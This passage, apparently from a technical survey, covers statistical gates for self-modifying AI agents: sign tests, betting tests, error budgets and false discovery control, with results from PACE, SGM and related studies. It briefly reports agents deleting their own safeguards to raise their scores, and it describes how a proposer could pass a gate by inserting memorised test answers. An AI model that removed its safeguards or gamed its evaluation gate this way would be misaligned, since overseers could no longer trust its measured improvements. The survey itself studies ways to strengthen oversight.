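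The guarantee limits errors only within each window, so they can still add up over a long run. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 steps permits almost three over 200 steps. Feng and colleagues conclude that no policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement, and they suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years. The policies also assume that the ranking of the models stays fairly stable over time, and they need new patient data at every step. A later FDA research project is meant to reduce the need for new data by reusing a central benchmark.

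### Gains that hide losses

Sensitivity and specificity are separate numbers, but most gates for self-modifying agents use a single average, which can rise even as the agent stops solving tasks it used to solve. Cai and colleagues analyse this by separating performance on tasks the incumbent fails from performance on *retained* tasks, which it already solves. A language model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a task that the incumbent solves 70% of the time counts as 70% retained and 30% failed.

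Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Let L be the average gain on failed tasks multiplied by Z, which expresses it as a contribution to the overall score. Let δ be the largest average change in either direction that the gate allows on retained tasks. In the worst case all of that change is loss, and retained tasks make up a share 1 − Z of the total, so:

change in overall score ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

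The candidate is therefore sure to be better overall if L exceeds (1 − Z) × δ. If the incumbent fails 40% of tasks and the gate allows an average change of 0.05 on the rest, L must exceed 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, which requires an average gain of more than 0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075 on the failed tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the candidate may break up to 30 of the 600 that worked, so it must fix more than 30 of the other 400 to be sure of an improvement.

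This condition limits only the average change across all retained tasks. The 30 broken tasks could all be of one kind, which would make the new version useless to people who rely on that kind. Cai and colleagues' stricter condition limits the average change within every group above a chosen size, but smaller groups take more data to estimate. Groups that make up a tenth of the retained tasks need about ten times as much data in the worst case.

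Bio-creep can also return, because the retained tasks are the ones that the *latest* incumbent solves. Suppose ten successive updates each fix 31 tasks and break 30. Each update meets the condition, and the system goes from solving 600 tasks to solving 610. But if the broken tasks all come from the original 600, the system can no longer solve 300 of the tasks that the first version solved. A gate that also reran the tasks solved by the original version would detect this loss.

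Comparing single runs can overstate both how many tasks a change fixes and how many it breaks. Suppose the incumbent solves each of 100 tasks 80% of the time. On one run it solves about 80 and fails about 20. If an identical copy then attempts the same tasks, it will appear to fix about 16 of the 20 failures and break about 16 of the 80 successes. A gate that checks only the failed tasks would register a large improvement even though nothing has changed. Averaging several fresh runs of both versions removes most of this error.

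Cai and colleagues base an acceptance rule, called Two-Gate, on the condition and add an allowance for measurement error to every term. If the estimates in the example could be off by 0.02 for L, 0.01 for Z and 0.05 for the retained change, the required L rises from 0.03 to 0.02 + 0.61 × 0.10 = 0.081. The candidate must then improve the failed tasks by about 20% on average instead of 7.5%.

### The ceiling

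The same inequality limits how far a system can improve under the rule. If the highest possible score is 1 and the incumbent scores J, a candidate can gain at most 1 − J by improving on the incumbent's failures. When 1 − J is no larger than (1 − Z) × δ, even a perfect candidate fails the test. The rule therefore stops accepting changes once the incumbent's score reaches 1 − (1 − Z) × δ, less an allowance for evaluation error. With Z = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, that score is 0.97 before the allowance.

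A system can score near 0.97 while failing 40% of tasks only if the score gives generous partial credit. With pass-or-fail scoring, the failure rate is 1 − J and shrinks as the system improves. The ceiling is then 1 / (1 + δ), or about 95.2% for δ = 0.05. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the ceiling to 99%, but the gate then rejects any candidate that disturbs the retained tasks by more than 1% on average.

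The ceiling exists because the rule counts the full allowed loss against every candidate. A second rule, Measured-margin, counts only each candidate's own estimated losses plus measurement error, so it can accept improvements beyond the ceiling. Evaluation still takes more runs as J approaches 1, because the remaining gains are small. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of candidate runs must grow at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − J), so halving the remaining gap at least doubles the bound. The bound is very low (four runs for a failure rate of 40% and a gap of one point), so it is useful for understanding how the number of runs grows but not for estimating how many are needed.

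In practice, a gate may stop progress long before any ceiling is reached. In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, researchers generated 288 outputs meant to improve a harness. They judged each valid candidate on 48 validation tasks and also evaluated the candidates on separate audit tasks, with three fresh runs per audit task. By the audit's estimates, about a third of the outputs contributed at least 0.05 on failed tasks and changed retained tasks by no more than 0.50, but the gate accepted only two outputs.

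That target was loose, because a permitted change of 0.50 on retained tasks guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of the time. Many of the rejected candidates may therefore not have been improvements, but at least one was. Its estimated contribution on the validation tasks was 0.146, nearly three times the requirement. The gate rejected it because, with only 48 tasks, the lower confidence bound fell short at 0.038. The additional runs later showed with 95% confidence that its overall gain on the audit tasks was at least 0.056.

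## Testing a single proposed change

Most self-modifying systems use *greedy acceptance*, which keeps a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent on the test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that nobody chooses this rule's error rate. The rate depends on how noisy the test set is, and it was 38% in the earlier 40-question example. A designer can instead set the rate at 5% by using a test at that level, but the rate holds only if the gate runs the test as designed.

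### Looking early and picking the winner

Suppose a gate has run 100 questions without a clear result. Running 100 more and testing again raises the probability that the change passes by luck, because the gate accepts if any one of its tests succeeds. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates this effect for medical trials that compare two equally good treatments at regular intervals and stop at the first difference significant at the 5% level.

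| Looks at the accumulating data | Chance of a false finding |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks at a trial's data, a false finding is certain. Ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one false finding, which is higher than the chance for ten looks at one trial, because successive looks share most of their data.

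Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each one, about 1% for ten looks. His example is a lymphoma trial analysed as if five looks had been planned, each requiring significance at the 1.58% level. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference is significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

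*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. An automated test of a proposed change can make the same check after every question.

Picking the best of several candidates has a similar effect. Suppose a proposer writes eight candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, and the gate tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Usually they aren't independent, because all eight candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent was unlucky on those questions, all eight look better by comparison. In Hu and Tang's experiments, this shared luck made up 40% to 56% of the noise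 variance. If it makes up 50%, the chance that at least one of the eight passes is about 22%.

The gate can correct for this by testing each of the eight candidates at one-eighth of the 5% level, about 0.6%. Or it can use separate development questions to pick the most promising candidate, then test only that one at the 5% level on new questions.

### Counting only the questions that differ

If each version answered its own random set of 40 questions, one might get an easier set by chance. If both versions solve about half of the question population, the difference between their scores would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 11 percentage points. Giving both versions the same 40 questions reduces the standard error to 8 points if their results differ on a quarter of the questions, and to 5 points if they differ on a tenth.

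A question that both versions solve, or both fail, doesn't help show which is better. A question is a *win* if only the candidate solves it and a *loss* if only the incumbent does. The candidate's score minus the incumbent's is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the total number of questions. The same relationship holds in the population the questions are drawn from, so if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a question on which they differ is no more likely to be a win than a loss.

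The exact *sign test*, also known as McNemar's exact test, uses this fact. With W wins among M differing questions, it computes the probability that M tosses of a fair coin give at least W heads:

p = [C(M, W) + C(M, W + 1) + … + C(M, M)] / 2^M

Here C(M, W) is the number of ways to choose W items out of M. The gate accepts a change if p is 5% or less, so it needed nine wins out of ten in the first section. Seven out of ten gives a p of 17%. With fewer than five differing questions, the gate can't accept any change, because even four wins out of four give a p of 1/16, or 6.25%.

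Randomness in a language model's answers produces wins as often as losses, so it doesn't invalidate the test. But it makes a real improvement harder to detect, so testing a noisier agent takes more questions.

The 5% guarantee holds only if the number of questions is fixed in advance and the results are tested once. If a gate tests a change after seven wins out of ten, then adds 40 more questions and tests again, the false positive rate can rise above 5%, as in Pocock's table.

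### A test by betting

An *anytime-valid test* keeps its error rate no matter how often the gate checks the results or when it stops testing. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the candidate is better. The gambler starts with wealth of 1 and, before each differing question, stakes half the current wealth on a win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error level.

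If the two versions are equally good, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. On average, the gambler loses money if the candidate is worse and makes money if it is better.

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5^7 = 17.1, just short of the threshold, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. After W wins and L losses, in any order, the wealth is 1.5^W × 0.5^L. Offsetting one loss takes about 1.7 wins. With five losses, the candidate needs 16 wins, which bring the wealth to 1.5^16 × 0.5^5 = 20.5.

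| Losses | Wins needed in the sign test | Wins needed in the betting test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 |

The betting test requires extra wins because it lets us check the result after every question. This makes it much less likely to accept a real improvement when the test set is small. In the example with 40 questions, of which 10 differ, the betting test accepts only if the first eight differing questions are all wins. A candidate that is ten percentage points better, and so wins 70% of differing questions, passes the betting test 6% of the time and the sign test 15% of the time. With 400 questions, of which 100 differ, the same candidate passes the betting test about 90% of the time and the sign test 99% of the time.

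In return, the betting test can stop early. With no limit on the number of questions, it accepts this candidate after a little over 40 differing questions on average, or about 170 questions in all. The gate can also reject early, for instance when the remaining questions can no longer bring the wealth to 20, and doing so never causes a false acceptance.

### Why the error rate is at most 5%

To prove this, suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 20 or after N differing questions, whichever comes first. The final wealth equals 1 plus the gains and losses on all the bets placed. The gambler decides whether to place each bet before seeing its result, and each bet has an expected gain of zero or less, so the expected final wealth is at most 1.

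Let p be the probability that the wealth reaches 20 within those N questions. If it does, the final wealth is at least 20. Otherwise the final wealth is at least zero, because the gambler never stakes more than the current wealth. So the expected final wealth is at least 20 × p. That expectation is also at most 1, so p is at most 1/20. This holds for every N, so the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%.

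This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. In general, if a quantity starts at 1, never goes negative and is never expected to rise, the chance that it ever reaches b is at most 1/b.

The true error rate is usually lower than the 5% bound. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, split the gap into three parts: the amount by which the wealth overshoots the threshold, the losses expected on unfavourable bets, and the wealth still in play when the test ends. For an equal candidate and unlimited questions, only the overshoot matters. The wealth can't land exactly on 20, and when it crosses it averages about 24, so the true error rate is about 1/24, or 4%. With a limit of 20 differing questions the rate is 2%, and with a limit of 10 it is 0.4%. De la Peña and colleagues show how a designer who can calculate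 the gap can lower the threshold and accept more good candidates at the same error level.

### From Wald's test to e-processes

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the first test of this kind, the *sequential probability ratio test*, during the Second World War. According to *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026), he was responding to the US Navy's need for more efficient tests. Wald's test compares two specific hypotheses. For each observation, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to what happened, and it multiplies these ratios together. Suppose one hypothesis is that the candidate wins 75% of differing questions and the other is that it wins 50%. A win then multiplies the running product by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, as in the betting game. Wald also set a lower limit at which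 the test stops in favour of the 50% hypothesis.

The betting test is therefore Wald's test, without the lower limit, for a candidate that wins 75% of the time. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) gives Wald's approximation for how long such a test takes when the candidate really is that good. It is the logarithm of 1/0.05 divided by the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per observation, which is about 23 differing questions here. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rate is faster on average for such a candidate.

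The same stake can be far too large for candidates with smaller advantages. Staking half the wealth each time makes it grow in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of differing questions. A candidate that is five points better on a test where a quarter of questions differ wins only 60% of those. The gambler's wealth then tends towards zero, even though every bet is favourable on average, because two losses in every five bets shrink it more than the three wins grow it. ZayxShawn suggests a larger question budget for small gains, but at this stake the gate will accept this candidate less than half the time, however many questions it asks.

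Wu and colleagues avoid relying on one stake by splitting the initial wealth equally among four gamblers, who stake 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. The test uses their total wealth, which is still fair for an equal candidate, so Ville's inequality applies. For the 60% candidate, the cautious gamblers typically bring the total to 20 after a little over 200 differing questions. The designer has to fix the split in advance, because choosing the most successful gambler afterwards would be another way of picking the winner.

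Wald's test never became common in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that one reason is that the test may go on indefinitely when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. Medical statisticians such as Peter Armitage and Pocock instead used stricter significance levels for interim looks. From the 1950s, Herbert Robbins and others developed tests that stay valid at any stopping time, but according to Ramdas and colleagues these remained a niche until about 2017. The gambler's wealth is an example of what is now called an *e-process*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, no matter when one stops. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) dates the term to about 2020.

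### The PACE experiments

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) applies the betting test with half stakes and a threshold of 20 to self-modifying agents. ZayxShawn's agents were Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The models stayed fixed, and a separate model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt per round. The gate tested every edit on the same 40 development questions. ZayxShawn then measured the effect of each accepted edit on 120 audit questions that the gate never used, and counted an acceptance as false if the audit score didn't rise.

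In one set of experiments, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing that instruction gave a large real gain. This set had five runs per setting. The other set had three runs per setting. In it, no large gain was available, and the agent answered with some randomness, as deployed agents do. The table gives averages per run, with changes in audit accuracy in percentage points.

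| Setting | Model size | Greedy: edits accepted | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: edits accepted | PACE: change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gain available | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Large gain available | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No large gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No large gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
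| No large gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the large gain was available, PACE accepted the edit that produced it and nothing else. Greedy acceptance found the gain too, but on the 3B model its results had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, against 4 for PACE. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did exactly as well as PACE on both models. These runs therefore support testing edits rather than accepting them greedily, but they don't show that betting is better than the sign test.

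PACE also graded 18% fewer development questions than greedy acceptance did. One early acceptance per run can't explain the whole reduction, so the gate presumably also stopped tests early when a change was unlikely to pass.

The planted gain was very easy to detect. A candidate that is 57 points better usually collects eight wins within about 14 questions, which is why PACE still found the gain with 20 development questions, or with an error level of 1%. With a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 18, although 17% of greedy's acceptances were harmful. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, and an 18-point gain produces a lead of about seven on 40 questions. Gains of a few points, which are more typical of a mature system, would almost never pass.

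When no large gain was available, greedy acceptance changed the prompt constantly. It is less certain that this did harm, because the loss of 3.1 points on the 1.5B model had a standard deviation of 7.0 across three runs. The audit also had a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points for one edit, so some edits counted as false may have been small improvements. PACE accepted one edit across three runs on each of the two smaller models, and the reported rates imply that both edits were false. On two other benchmarks, one of arithmetic and one of science questions, there was also no large gain to find. Greedy acceptance again adopted 12 to 16 edits per run, and PACE adopted none.

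Hu and Tang saw a similar decline under greedy acceptance in exploratory runs, but not in a larger study whose plan they fixed in advance. In that study, on a task of classifying bank customers' messages, greedy loops with 16 test questions ended an average of 0.6 points below where they started, which is within the noise.

Hu and Tang also compared acceptance rules one decision at a time. In each decision, a rule considered the best-scoring of up to four rewritten prompts on a fresh sample of questions, and they measured the effect of its choice on other questions. The table shows the average gain per decision in percentage points. The last row is an ideal rule that always makes the best choice.

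| Rule | 16 questions | 64 questions | 128 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| Sign test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Ideal | +1.40 | +1.48 | +1.61 |

With 16 questions, greedy acceptance did harm and PACE almost never accepted a change. With 128, greedy acceptance did about as well as either test. Between 34% and 39% of the changes it accepted were harmful, but the useful ones outweighed them. A strict test is most valuable when the test set is small or a harmful change would do serious damage. Every rule here captured less than half of the available gain.

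### When the test questions helped shape the candidate

PACE's 5% guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so limiting the run-level error takes a higher threshold for each test.

Even for one candidate, the proof requires every bet to be fair or unfavourable, given everything that happened before, when the candidate is no better. Reusing the 40 questions can break this condition. Suppose the proposer has seen the development questions and adds to the prompt the answers to eight that the incumbent fails. If nothing else changes, the candidate wins all eight, the wealth reaches 25.6 and the gate accepts. The chance of false acceptance is 100%, because the candidate is no better on the population. Ville's inequality is still true, but it doesn't limit false acceptances here because the bets favoured the candidate.

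Milder fitting also raises the chance of false acceptance. Suppose the two versions are equally good on the population and differ on 20 of the 40 questions, but tuning has given the candidate a 60% chance of winning each of those 20. The chance of false acceptance then rises from 2% to 11%, more than double the stated maximum.

ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem treats each candidate as given and leaves the effect of reusing test questions to experiment. The experiments barely test this effect. The proposer in the published algorithm receives only the current prompt, so it gets information about the 40 questions only through which edits the gate accepted, and PACE accepted at most one edit per run on average. A proposer that reads its own failures on the test questions, as SICA can, would get far more information. The low false-acceptance rate also did not carry over completely when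 Sun and colleagues ran a similar 5% test on a reused test set, where it made a few false acceptances.

Wu and colleagues restore the condition by freezing the candidate before drawing its test questions. If the questions come from a fixed pool, new random draws keep the bets fair even when some questions have appeared before, but the test then measures improvement on that pool. A candidate that has memorised answers from the pool is better on it and will pass. To show improvement on the population, the test must use questions that had no influence on the candidate.

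## Sharing one error budget across the whole run

A gate that tests 200 useless changes at the 5% level accepts about ten of them on average, even if every test works as designed. To limit the error of the whole run, a designer can set a total *error budget* δ and give each test a share of it. Wu and colleagues built the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) around such a budget.

### The run-level theorem

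Number the tests in a run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let α_k be the error level of test k. SGM's theorem has two conditions:

- Whatever happened before test k, the test accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent with probability at most α_k.
- In every possible run, the levels of all the tests add up to no more than δ.

The chance that the run ever makes a false acceptance is then at most δ.

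This is true because, given any history before test k, the chance of a false acceptance is zero if the candidate is better than the incumbent and, by the first condition, at most α_k if it isn't. Test k therefore adds at most α_k to the expected number of false acceptances, and all the tests together add at most δ. As with the union bound, the chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the expected number, so it is at most δ.

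The tests don't need to be independent here either. A test's level can even depend on earlier results, as long as the gate sets it before reading the new test's data.

With δ = 5%, a run has at least a 95% chance of accepting only real improvements. In that case the system's true score never falls, as long as the score's definition stays the same and the gate installs the version it tested. Self-Harness would fail the second condition because its merges are untested. Cai and colleagues prove that if every accepted change comes with a guaranteed minimum gain, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final system beats the original by at least the sum of those minimums. For example, twelve accepted changes with a guaranteed gain of one point each would make it at least 12 points better.

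### Dividing the budget

If the run will contain at most K tests, the simplest choice is to give each one δ/K. The drawback is that the designer has to name K in advance and stop there. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) raises the same difficulty for clinical trials with no fixed number of hypotheses. ("Familywise error rate" is the statisticians' name for run-level error.)

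In an open-ended run, the shares must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One option is to run test k at level δ/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first K shares add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which approaches δ as K grows but never exceeds it.

In a run with a 5% budget, the tenth test's level is 5% divided by 110 (10 × 11), or about 0.045%. This raises the betting test's threshold from 20 to 2,200. At half stakes, passing then takes 19 straight wins, compared with eight without a shared budget. The eighteenth win brings the wealth to 1,478 and the nineteenth to 2,217.

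The table compares the two schedules. The last two columns apply the sign test to the earlier 400-question example, where the versions differ on 100 questions and the candidate is ten points better.

| Test | Error level | Wealth needed in the betting test | Straight wins needed | Sign test: wins needed out of 100 | Sign test: power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any test, no shared budget | 5% | 20 | 8 | 59 | 99% |
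| Any test, δ/K with K = 100 | 0.05% | 2,000 | 19 | 67 | 78% |
| Any test, δ/K with K = 1,000 | 0.005% | 20,000 | 25 | 70 | 55% |
| Test 1, δ/[k(k + 1)] | 2.5% | 40 | 10 | 61 | 98% |
| Test 10, δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 | 67 | 78% |
| Test 100, δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 | 73 | 30% |
| Test 1,000, δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.000005% | 20 million | 42 | 77 | 8% |

The open-ended schedule is more lenient than an equal split over 100 tests for the first nine tests and stricter from the tenth on. Its power keeps falling if the test set stays the same size. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, call this the main weakness of all such schedules and note that the chance of accepting anything tends to zero.

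A gate with more questions can meet the rising threshold for many tests, because the number of wins needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. For the same candidate, the betting test needs about 170 questions on average at a threshold of 20, about 415 at test 10 and about 900 at test 1,000. A small test set can fall short by the second test. If results differ on ten of 40 questions, winning all ten raises the wealth only to 58. That is enough for the first test, but the second requires 120.

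Schedules that shrink more slowly leave more for late tests, but their sums are easy to get wrong. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, considers the level δ/[2k log²(k + 1)], which adds up to about 1.69δ over all tests. A designer who used it with a nominal budget of 5% would have a guarantee of only 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with about 3.39 makes the sum equal δ. Compared with δ/[k(k + 1)], the corrected schedule gives more to the first test (61% of the budget), less to each of the next fifty or so, and more to every test after that, with a level about six times as high by test 1,000.

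Some methods save error budget by taking each test's p-value into account. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, propose ADDIS-Spending, which combines two such savings. In one of them, a test uses no budget if its p-value falls below a chosen cutoff, and more than its level otherwise. With a cutoff of 50%, for example, a test with a p-value above the cutoff uses twice its level. This saves budget when many candidates are good. But according to *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024), the proof for such adaptive spending needs independent p-values, whereas plain spending works under any dependence. Adaptive spending is therefore unsuitable for most self-modifying systems.

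### Why rejected candidates count

A test should count against the error budget even if it rejects its candidate. The rejection does no harm, but the test *could* have accepted a bad change. Suppose only acceptances counted, and the system kept testing useless candidates, each with a 2.5% chance of passing, until one passed. One would pass eventually, after 40 attempts on average if the tests are independent, but only a single test at 2.5% would be counted against the budget.

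SGM first screens each proposal on a small sample and runs a full test, called a confirmation, only on those that look promising. The confirmation must use fresh data, as must any test that follows selection by score. A proposal that fails the screening uses none of the error budget, because the gate couldn't have adopted it. If 40 of 1,000 proposals pass the screening, the last confirmation is run at level δ/1,640. If every proposal used some of the budget, the thousandth would be tested at about δ/1,000,000. Wu and colleagues originally presented this "confirm-triggered" spending as an innovation. In the revised paper, it gives exactly the same results as ordinary spending that counts the same confirmations, and they no longer claim an advantage for it.

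Restarting the budget breaks the second condition of the theorem. If a team uses up ten successive budgets of 5%, the levels add up to 50%. The chance of at least one false acceptance across the ten runs can then be as high as 50%, or 40% if the runs are independent. Renaming the system or starting a new "phase" does not change the sum.

A milder practice is to restart the error budget after each accepted change, as a reward for progress. Feng and colleagues observe that the FDA in effect does this already, because every new clinical trial gets a fresh budget. But a false acceptance restarts the budget just as a real improvement does. A run with 100 real improvements would restart the budget at least 100 times and could make about five false acceptances on average.

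### SGM's experiments

In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues compare SGM with a simpler gate that screens proposals the same way but confirms each at the 5% level, with no shared budget. They first compare the two on the numerical integration problem described earlier.

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Evaluations per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
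| Screening, then a 5% test | none in 2,000 | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test with a shared 5% budget (SGM) | none in 2,000 | 77.66% | 2,848 |

SGM removed all the observed errors but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. The gate without a shared budget also removed them all, with slightly fewer evaluations than SGM and a marginally higher score, so the benefit here came from confirming promising changes on fresh data. Under the stricter accuracy requirement, screening alone made no errors and all three gates finished at 60.96%, but SGM used about three times as many evaluations as screening.

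A shared budget can prevent more errors on the synthetic workload, because 30% of its proposals have no effect. Nearly all of SGM's reduction in run-level error there involved these proposals. Each observation is a win or a loss, and a confirmation may use up to 512 observations. SGM also accepted fewer real improvements than the simpler gate, and the loss depended on their size. When the larger improvements won 62.5% of observations, SGM accepted 5.0 improvements per run and the simpler gate 5.4. When they won only 55%, SGM accepted 0.3 and the simpler gate 1.3, so the system lost three-quarters of its improvements to the shared budget.

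Wu and colleagues also calculated why so few of the smaller improvements passed. A 55% candidate that reaches confirmation has a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level of the tenth test. Part of the problem is that their betting test uses a fixed stake that is slightly too large for such a candidate. The best possible test would pass it 73% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 15% of the time at the tenth test's level with 512 observations, so even a better test would need more data to pass such candidates often under this schedule.

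The third experiment changes a model's weights. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, for 90 passes through the training data. Then, in each of two rounds, they trained three copies further at different learning rates and proposed the copy that scored best on development images. The gate used the sign test to compare that copy with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images. The significance levels for the two rounds were 2.5% and 0.83%, the first two shares of a 5% error budget.

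In the first round, the candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, a gain of 12 points, and the gate accepted it. The second candidate looked 0.4 points better on the development images but had 401 wins and 405 losses on the test draws, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 audit images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%. The rejected candidate scored 77.39%, so rejecting it made little visible difference. The experiment shows that the procedure can run from start to finish on real training, but not what the shared budget adds, because a plain 5% test would have made the same two decisions.

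The revised paper no longer counts several earlier results as certified improvements. The original paper labelled changes to a CIFAR-10 image classifier and to an agent for the LunarLander game as accepted, even though the lower confidence bounds in its own graphs were below zero.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) studies self-improving agents that delete their own safeguards. In a simulation based on AppWorld, an agent benchmark, a betting test with a shared error budget removed most of the risk of false acceptance, but it also removed most of the small real gains. In a second environment, OpsSim, the budget helped little because deleting the safeguard actually raised the score. An error budget can only limit the acceptance of changes that don't improve what the gate measures.

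Running time can limit testing as much as a shortage of data can. Sengupta designed a coding agent whose harness edits had to pass a gate with a shared error budget, but left the gate out of the reported runs on real software problems. One round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the other scheduled components combined.

### Limiting the share of false acceptances instead

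When most accepted changes are good, a designer may care more about keeping false acceptances rare than about avoiding them entirely. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of acceptances that are false, where the share is counted as zero if a run accepts nothing. Over 200 acceptances, a 5% false discovery rate allows ten false ones on average. A 5% limit on run-level error is stricter, because at most one run in 20 may contain any false acceptance.

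The rate is an average, so the errors may also come in clumps. A procedure meets the 5% limit if nine runs in ten have no false acceptances and the tenth has 100 out of 200. Robertson and colleagues describe a stricter measure, the *false discovery exceedance*, which is the chance that the share of acceptances that are false ever rises above a chosen limit.

Ten false acceptances in 200 are tolerable if most of them do nothing, or if the developer can find and undo the harmful ones before they matter. Website experiments are the standard example, since a company that runs tens of thousands of them a year can restore an old page. Feng and colleagues suggest limiting a ratio when the aim is improvement on average and occasional drops are acceptable. Restoring an agent's prompt from last week is easy, but restoring files the agent deleted this week may not be, and later changes may depend on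 the faulty one. Sengupta gives irreversibility as the reason SGM controls the chance of even one error.

The size of the errors also matters. If 190 real improvements add 0.1 points each and ten harmful changes subtract two points each, the system ends up one point worse than it started, with a false share of 5%.

Methods for controlling the false discovery rate one test at a time began with *alpha-investing*, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008. The gate starts with a sum of "alpha-wealth". Each test uses some of it, and each acceptance restores some. If the gate keeps accepting changes, it can keep testing without its significance levels shrinking toward zero.

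The simplest version to follow is e-LORD, from *e-GAI* (2025). Test k uses α_k/(R + 1) of the error budget, where α_k is its error level and R is the number of changes accepted before it. The total used by all tests must not exceed the target q. If test k makes a false acceptance, the run will end with at least R + 1 accepted changes, so this error adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of accepted changes that are false acceptances. The chance of the error is at most α_k, so its expected contribution is at most α_k/(R + 1), the amount the test used. The expected contributions therefore total at most q. Like the run-level theorem, this argument requires only the first condition and does not assume independence.

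Earlier acceptances can lower the threshold a lot when the run controls the false discovery rate. Under the open-ended schedule, test 200 would need a wealth of 804,000 to keep the run-level error below 5%. To keep the false discovery rate below 5% instead, with 100 earlier acceptances, the same share of the error budget gives a level 101 times as high, and the threshold falls to about 8,000. With no earlier acceptances, the threshold stays at 804,000. That makes sense because in a run with nothing to find, every acceptance is false, so a 5% false discovery rate is the same as a 5% run-level error.

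Two older methods use p-values. LORD ("significance Levels based On Recent Discovery") sets each test's significance level according to when earlier candidates were accepted. *SAFFRON* (2018) adds an estimate of how much of the error budget has been used on useless candidates. As *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains, tests with promising p-values use none of SAFFRON's budget, so it can accept more candidates than LORD when many are clearly good. Dependence between p-values is again a problem for a self-modifying system. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the proofs from independent p-values to some that are positively related over short stretches. Without such a condition, the guarantee covers only the expected number of false acceptances divided by the expected number of acceptances. The e-value versions,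 e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, avoid this problem by using e-values from tests such as the betting test.

All of these methods can let early correct acceptances offset later false ones. If the first 95 acceptances are real and the next five are all false, the false share is still only 5%. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) calls this *piggybacking* and proposes a measure that gives recent decisions more weight. Piggybacking is a serious danger for self-modifying systems because they tend to find their big, easy gains first. The measure also addresses the opposite problem, *alpha-death*, in which a long stretch without acceptances leaves the gate with almost no error budget for later tests.

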